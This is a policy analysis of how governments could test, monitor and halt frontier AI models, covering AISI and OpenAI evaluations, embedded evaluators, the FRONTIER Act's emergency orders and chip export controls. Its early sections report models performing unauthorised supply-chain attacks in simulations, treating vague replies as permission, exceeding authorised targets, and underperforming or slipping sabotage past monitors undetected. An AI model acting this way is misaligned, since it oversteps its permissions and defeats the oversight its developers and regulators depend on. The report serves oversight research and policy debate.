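In September AISI deliberately tested for the same kind of behavior. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers used language models to simulate the whole environment, so that the model could attack without touching a real system, and again switched off the hacking filters. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net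 Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

OpenAI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI drew on the lessons of the Hugging Face breach to build an evaluation with very hard or impossible tasks, and reports that Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI was looking for a failure it already knew about,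 which is the kind a developer is best able to train away. AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more skilled model. Still, a regulator would have judged Astra safer than Sol if it had only OpenAI's figures, and more dangerous if it had only AISI's. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which AISI gives as the main limitation of its simulations.

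Besides a model's actions, testers can examine its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's monitors rely on it heavily, so they work well only if agents write down what they are doing. This has become less dependable with Astra, which OpenAI says controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past them.

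OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. That is a fair qualification, but a regulator would most need the chain of thought when a model really was trying to hide something. The monitors have other gaps too. In October METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system after spending three weeks attacking it.

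### The developer's own case

A *safety case* moves the burden of proof. An official no longer has to show that a model is misaligned, because the developer has to argue, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written such cases for decades. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that a developer should be able to support if it is to go on building frontier models safely, all of them about whether a model subverts the controls on itself or its successors:

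- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
- The developer would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI would have struggled to make some of these claims in 2026 because of the training run that reinforced attempts to get around the rules. Its findings on Astra weaken any claim that it would detect subversive reasoning. Showing that a model never attempted subversion inside the company requires complete records of internal use and someone who can search them.

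The main advantage of a safety case is that a regulator can reject a weak one without proving anything about the model's goals. The main drawback is that the developer, which has the most to gain, writes the case and holds nearly all the evidence. Officials would need enough expertise to notice what the developer left out.

### What test errors mean for a power to halt

Suppose a regulator reviews 20 models, of which 2 are dangerous. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. These are the average results:

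| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Safe | 1.8 | 16.2 | 18 |
| Total | 3.4 | 16.6 | 20 |

Fewer than half of the flagged models (1.6 of 3.4, or 47%) are dangerous. There are nine times as many safe models as dangerous ones, so even this fairly accurate test flags more safe models than dangerous ones. If the errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that the regulator flags at least one safe model and a 36% chance that it passes at least one dangerous model.

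Halting every flagged model would stop 1.6 dangerous models but also cause 1.8 needless halts. That is worthwhile if a dangerous model left running does more than about 1.1 times as much damage as a needless halt. A halt of a week or two easily meets this condition, since a misaligned model could corrupt its successors in that time. The condition is harder to meet if the halt lasts a year and a competitor moves ahead. A flag is therefore a good reason to pause a model briefly and examine it more closely, but not to ban it permanently.

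If the regulator gives the flagged models a second test with the same error rates and halts only those that fail both, it halts about 1.5 models, 88% of which are dangerous, but the number of dangerous models that get through rises from 0.4 to 0.72. This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but two tests that both depend on reading the chain of thought would probably miss the same model.

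The real error rates of tests for misalignment are unknown. To measure them, testers would need models they already knew were misaligned in realistic ways, and this sample would leave out the models that hide their misalignment best. A company could fairly contest an order to halt on that ground alone, and critics could also fairly argue that passing the tests is weak evidence that a model is aligned.

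### Learning from inside the company

Much of what tests miss is in a company's logs or known to its staff. Incident reports are the easiest way for a regulator to get this information, but the company first has to notice the incident and then decide that it meets the legal definition. In November California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If this allegation is true, officials would see only a small part of the problem under a rule that covers only the most serious incidents.

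Whistleblowers can report what a company would rather leave out, but they take a large personal risk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI disputes Balesni and Korbak's account and told CNBC that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. California's AI law protects only warnings to officials, so it may not help an employee who talks to a private evaluator.

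Auditors depend less on people coming forward, because they can request documents that nobody volunteers. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would give auditors duties under federal law. But yearly audits are slow to catch changes in a model that is updated every week.

In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised closer scrutiny by *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's. They can follow a model through training, read internal records and question staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the behavior arose much earlier in development.

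Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge a redaction in public. Other evaluators have less favourable terms; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

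On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for subversion in training, tests and internal deployment (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the company's alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

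Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches them, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the scheme because OpenAI adopted it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

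In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but are not allowed to publish any results about it. This is the restriction that matters most for internal deployment. The unredacted report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce mentions no regulator among the recipients.

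### Secrecy, independence and too few experts

The companies worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, and Anthropic adds that some safety information would help malicious actors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve whole reports. The worry about disclosure is legitimate, but evaluators often need the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains its models, to judge the risk. METR's terms at Anthropic are a workable compromise for the public version of a report. A regulator could receive the rest in confidence, as bank supervisors do.

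Independence is harder to secure while companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties. Some non-profits limit their financial ties. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models, and Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI. But evaluators that refuse money still depend on the companies for access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. A law that let the state appoint evaluators and guaranteed their access would deal with much of this problem.

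It would not supply the evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. METR is also working at both companies, and one proposal to protect trade secrets would bar evaluators from being embedded at one laboratory while working at another, which would leave even fewer people available to each. Small teams can still find serious problems, as the two people who spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitors did, but clearing a model as safe takes far more work than finding one fault in it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, but most of the people trained with that money will be ready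 too late to evaluate the models now in use.

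## Could a government order a laboratory to stop, and would the order work?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, and within hours no customer could use them. The order relied on export law, so it did not bar Anthropic's American staff from using the models. No other existing federal power clearly lets an official stop a laboratory from using its own model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would create such a power. The value of that power would depend on how early officials learn of a danger and whether they can check that a laboratory has stopped.

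### Existing emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders, fill them ahead of other work, and direct where scarce materials and facilities go. Congress wrote it to speed up production, so it is poorly suited to ordering a company not to use something. A president could try assigning a laboratory's computers to defense work, which would leave the model nothing to run on, but that would be a new reading of the act and the laboratory would probably sue. The act works better for gathering information. In 2023, President Joe Biden used it in an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

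After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the act an even weaker basis than export law for restricting a model, partly because the act bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The act suits internal deployment even less, because there may be no foreign interest to block when American engineers use an American model on American servers.

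A president could also try to seize a data center without a statute authorizing it. President Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills without one in 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. Under Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have often followed, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has ruled the action out. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953, so a president could not use it to take over a laboratory.

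### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Export law is the only power officials have used to take a model away from its users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to a smaller group, but had stronger safeguards against misuse, including for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way past the safeguards.

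According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter it received from the Commerce Department on 12 June required it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic complied while publicly disputing the reasons, so this was government compulsion. Commerce let some organizations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement withdrawing the letter.

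Commerce often sends chip companies letters like this one, which privately tell a single company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Its legal basis was doubtful. A customer who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never receives the weights or the code, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that Commerce has long treated comparable cloud computing as a service, not an export. The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence in a few listed countries, but it applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible, but notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. A company sued on 23 June,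 and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

Export law applies more clearly to the weights themselves, because they are the technology. But a control on weights would restrict only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and Rozenshtein points out that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Export law could therefore bar part of a laboratory's staff from a dangerous model while the rest continued to use it internally to build the next one.

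### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier that year did not involve an order to stop a model. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic could still train its models, use them internally and sell them to others.

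Courts have split over supply chain risk designations. A federal court in California set aside one designation in August, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling.

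A government could use its purchasing to discourage unsafe internal deployment, for instance by refusing to buy from a laboratory that ignores warnings about a model. This only works if the laboratory needs the contract. In this case, the Pentagon was also pressing for fewer restrictions, and the appeals court accepted that training restrictions into a model can count as manipulating it. The same statute could therefore threaten a laboratory that makes its models more cautious than a government customer wants.

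### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict all or part of a frontier model's development, deployment or "internal use". The Secretary could, for example, bar a laboratory from using a model to write training code but let its staff study the model in a sealed environment.

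The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", one that is present or impending. As in California's law, the harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The Secretary does not have to show what the model's goals are, which avoids the hardest problem in testing. But he does have to predict a very large harm, and that is difficult for some of the worst internal failures. For example, a model that quietly corrupts its successor's training data may never cause a single incident that anyone could have foreseen.

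Much of the warning would come from private verifiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each very large developer would have to hire a licensed verification organization, which could see unredacted records at any time. A developer is very large if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who decides whether to act. Smaller frontier developers would have no verifier, but the Secretary could still send them orders.

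The Secretary can act quickly with a *provisional order*, which takes effect on delivery and requires only a preliminary determination. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The order expires within 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide and bears the burden of justifying the order. The order lapses seven days after that decision, so a developer that requests a hearing on the first day can be free of it by about day 37 unless a final order follows. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

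A *final order* requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. He must lift an order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed.

No court could block a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on a constitutional claim. A laboratory could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn the order for being arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because he or she would have decided differently. A laboratory could therefore lose the use of a model for six weeks before any judge looked at the evidence.

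Unless it says otherwise, an order also covers versions made by changing the named model's weights and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, apparently to account for models that build other models. The rule on outputs leaves a gap because it applies only to models developed after the order is delivered. If a laboratory has already finished the successor, the Secretary has to name it separately.

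Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Under Jackson's reasoning in *Youngstown*, a president who ignored it would be acting where his power is weakest. But an official could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason. The June letter was about exports, and Commerce might give that reason again.

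### Three other proposals

Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes nearly the same harm threshold and a similar 72-hour report from outside evaluators. The main difference is that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend it. After June, the company has an obvious interest in that safeguard, although it had called for a power to block unsafe deployments before the letter arrived.

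Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would have to maintain the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order them to use it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* gives the trigger as an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. These thresholds are far lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the order would come only after an incident. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as applying to deployed models, so it is unclear how far it would cover a model used only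 inside a company.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes a ban on developing or deploying AI systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

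This bill covers internal deployment most completely, because it stops a model before there is anything to deploy. The difficulty is how it defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems. Laboratories already use models to speed up research, and AISI's tests have shown that models can break into secured systems. Depending on how the criteria combine, the ban might apply to models now in use. Supporters might well accept that result, but the ban would then shut down much of the existing industry.

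| Proposal | Who could stop a model? | What would trigger a stop? | Does it cover internal use? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes, expressly | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Nearly the same | Apparently, since it covers "use" | Private draft, not introduced |
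| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Unclear | Introduced in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Building a system that meets the definition | Yes, from development onward | Introduced in both chambers |

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its new members take their seats in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu plans to press for his bill in the new Congress. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. However, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker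 than the federal one, while the original would block all new state duties in the same areas. Her version would also widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency power.

Democrats won both chambers in November. They will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and he has so far preferred voluntary measures.

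### Would an order have stopped the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI worked out that they were its own on 20 July. If section 8 had been law then, even an order issued within an hour of that discovery would have come a week after the intrusion ended, and could only have prevented another one. If the Secretary had served a provisional order on 21 July and replaced it with a final order on the provisional order's last day, the two would have kept the models restricted until 3 December.

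OpenAI had already stopped the runs itself, so an order would mainly have kept it from restarting them too soon. That would have had some value, because its staff had restarted tests once that month, shortly before the breach. But an order binds only the developer it names and those working with it, so one against OpenAI would not have covered Anthropic's Mythos 5, which misbehaved in AISI's tests later that month.

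The better opportunity came on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, when a security alert went off and the on-call staff let the test continue. A verifier inside the company might have noticed. The bill also makes loss of control a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, which is broader than California's definition. But the Secretary would probably have struggled to find an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that day, when the only evidence was that a group of agents was using the internet when they were not supposed to. Even the breach fell far short of those numbers, and Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories have recently disclosed reached them.

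Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, identified this weakness on the day the bill was introduced. It wants the government to have tools for making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A modest tool of this kind would let Commerce require a laboratory to pause one activity for a few days after a serious alert and explain what happened. Such a pause could have a much lower threshold than a 45-day order because a mistake would do much less harm.

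### Penalties

A developer that defied an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A laboratory with revenue running at $47 billion a year takes in about $129 million a day, so the fine for one violation would be under 8% of its daily revenue. Over the 45 days of a provisional order, one continuing violation would cost at most $450 million, while the laboratory took in about $5.8 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that the Kill Switch Act's maximum is $20 million a day, or about 16% of daily revenue.

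A laboratory's revenue shows what it could afford to pay, but it doesn't measure what the laboratory would gain by disobeying. A model used only internally brings in no sales, but it can give a company a lead over competitors, and the company might consider six weeks of faster research worth $450 million. The criminal penalty should deter executives more. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs others to, faces up to 10 years in prison. The Attorney General could also get an injunction just by showing that a violation had happened or was about to. Few American companies would openly defy an order backed by both. The more likely problem is that a team keeps using the model without anyone outside knowing.

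### What a laboratory would have to do

The June order was easy to obey because customers reached Fable 5 through servers that Anthropic controlled. Even so, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for internal tools, old model names and automatic fallback settings that might still send requests to the suspended models. A laboratory's own systems have many more such connections.

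The laboratory would first need a list of every running copy of the model. Compiling one could be difficult, as OpenAI lost track of what its own agents were doing in July. An agent might also have copied itself elsewhere or scheduled a program to start later, so besides stopping the known jobs, staff would have to cancel the passwords and access keys the agents had used and search for anything they had left behind. Staff would also have to replace the model wherever it did necessary work. If it had been watching for intruders, for example, switching it off suddenly could leave the laboratory less secure.

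The laboratory would also have to secure the model's weights, because someone can restart the model in minutes as long as a copy is on a connected machine. Deleting every copy would destroy evidence and prevent researchers from finding out what went wrong, so it is more sensible to move the weights to isolated storage that no one can open alone. OpenAI did something similar when it quarantined the weights of the main model involved in July.

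Some of the machines may be abroad. Section 8 binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows of the order and works with them to get around it. An American laboratory that rents servers in another country would therefore have to stop its model there too, which it could usually do remotely. The order has much less force against a foreign data-center owner with no business in the United States, particularly if the host country's government wants the model to keep running.

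Commerce would also have to check whether the laboratory had complied, and Section 8 provides no inspectors. The licensed verifiers could check the largest companies, but there are few verifiers and they would be relying on the company's own records. The Kill Switch Act would help if Congress combined the two bills, because a laboratory that already had to build and maintain a shutdown system would be more likely to be able to find every copy of its model in an emergency.

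### Objections to the power

The most practical objection is that officials will halt safe models. Tests for misalignment are poor, and a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, so one mistake could hold up a safe model for six weeks. Anthropic argued in June that a minor jailbreak should not justify recalling a product, because by that standard no company could release a new model. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* counters that when the danger may be serious and fast, it is safer to stop first and settle the technical merits later. This argument is persuasive for a few days, but it weakens with each week that the government does not produce its evidence. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence in June.

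Many people who otherwise favour the power worry about political abuse. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order against a company that was already suing his department, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the California court found that the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to retaliate for the company's public statements. Section 8 would give the new power to the same cabinet officer who sent the June letter. He would have to consult an Under Secretary for AI Security, but he would appoint that official and could ignore the advice.

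The bill improves on a secret letter because the Secretary would have to describe the danger, send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions. But provisional orders would not have to be public, and those are the orders that no judge could review on ordinary grounds. Anthropic's draft is better on this point. Getting a judge's approval need not take long, since federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in an emergency. A good compromise would let Commerce stop a model immediately but make the order expire within a week or so unless a judge confirmed it.

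Critics also fear that large companies will capture the process. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a commentary that discloses one writer's seat on Amazon's board, warns that government intervention could end with only a few models getting through. A licensing system does carry this risk, because newcomers can't start without permission and established companies help write the tests. The risk is smaller with emergency orders, because a developer needs no approval until something appears to be wrong. A company with many models and a large legal department would still survive an order more easily than a start-up with one model.

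The exemption for lawful federal activity is harder to defend. Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" does not count as catastrophic, whatever its size. The best argument for the exemption is that a Commerce Secretary should not be able to switch off a system the military relies on, and that the armed forces have their own chain of command. But a model doing classified work can be misaligned too, and the agency using it may be reluctant to give it up. The exemption might also protect a laboratory that runs a dangerous model under a defense contract, if its lawyers can argue that the work is the government's own. Congress could instead give a separate reviewer with security clearance the same power to order such systems stopped.

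## How far can one government hold back developers abroad?

The US government cannot issue an emergency order to a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou. It can restrict the laboratory's access to advanced chips, because a few firms in the United States and friendly countries make nearly all of them. This can delay a foreign laboratory by months, but it does not make the laboratory's models safer. People debating export controls often confuse delaying a laboratory with making its models safer.

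### Who can block a chip

Companies in several countries help make an AI chip. An American company, Nvidia or AMD, designs it with software from American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then usually manufactures it. TSMC depends on toolmakers, above all the Dutch firm ASML. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* describes ASML as the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. The rest of the top five toolmakers are three American firms and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

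MacroPolo's undated *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts TSMC's share of advanced chip production at 90% and American firms' share of design at 85%. It puts China's share at 5% of design and 2% of manufacturing equipment.

Memory may be an even tighter bottleneck. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed it data quickly, and only three major suppliers make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. All three are effectively sold out, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The four chip designers that Epoch AI tracked used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, so a new buyer could in principle outbid phone makers for wafers, but hardly anyone has spare memory to sell. The South Korean suppliers also depend on other companies. Garg (2026),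 in *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*, reports that SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of ASML's machines by the end of 2027.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could each hold up production of advanced chips by refusing export licenses. The Netherlands and Japan have required licenses for some advanced chipmaking tools since 2023. The United States has the widest reach because nearly every advanced chip plant uses American tools or software.

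### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Export controls ordinarily apply to goods that leave the country. The *foreign direct product rule*, which dates from 1959, extends American controls to some goods that have never been in the United States. Under the rule, a foreign company needs an American license to send a product to a restricted country or customer if it made the product directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment comes from such technology.

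If a Chinese firm designs a powerful AI chip and asks TSMC to make it, TSMC needs the US government's permission to deliver it. This is true even if the chip contains no American parts, because TSMC's plant uses American tools. TSMC complies because it can't easily replace those tools or its American customers.

The United States has used this rule more and more. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, added new versions covering more foreign-made goods. On the same day, the department restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies to the Entity List, a blacklist of those that need a license to receive American goods, according to Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025).

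### Many approvals, few deliveries

The US then loosened its export controls. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the H200 Nvidia's second-best AI chip. In January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

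According to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, the licenses required exporters to certify that American buyers had sufficient supply and that the Chinese customer had sufficient security procedures. A third party also had to test the chips in the United States. China could import at most half as many of the chips as American customers bought, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

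In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26%, by May (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

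None of these chips had shipped by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that deliveries had started but were "very few", as the South China Morning Post reported. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

The chips would have made a large difference if they had arrived. The 75,000 H200s approved for Alibaba could have performed 10^26 operations, the state laws' threshold for a frontier model, in about 39 days. This assumes that an H200 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second and that a training run achieves 40% of that.

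Smuggling also gets chips into China. Forkast, a news site, describes a network worth $160 million that the Justice Department broke up in December 2025. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 chips, or 0.6% of the number BIS approved. Investigators don't find every case, so the total could be far larger. Still, licensing policy could change China's supply by more than any single smuggling ring could.

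### Megaspeed

Enforcement has been slow. The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that was a major Nvidia customer. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted chips to China, which it denies. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list the next month. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months later. By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly lost his job over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and members of both parties were demanding action.

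BIS didn't need proof of smuggling to act. The rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. Limited staff may explain part of the delay. Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened when he asked Congress in July for another $215 million, according to Legis1, which covers congressional hearings. Lau and colleagues summarise another explanation from the New York Times, which reported that Commerce agents had investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

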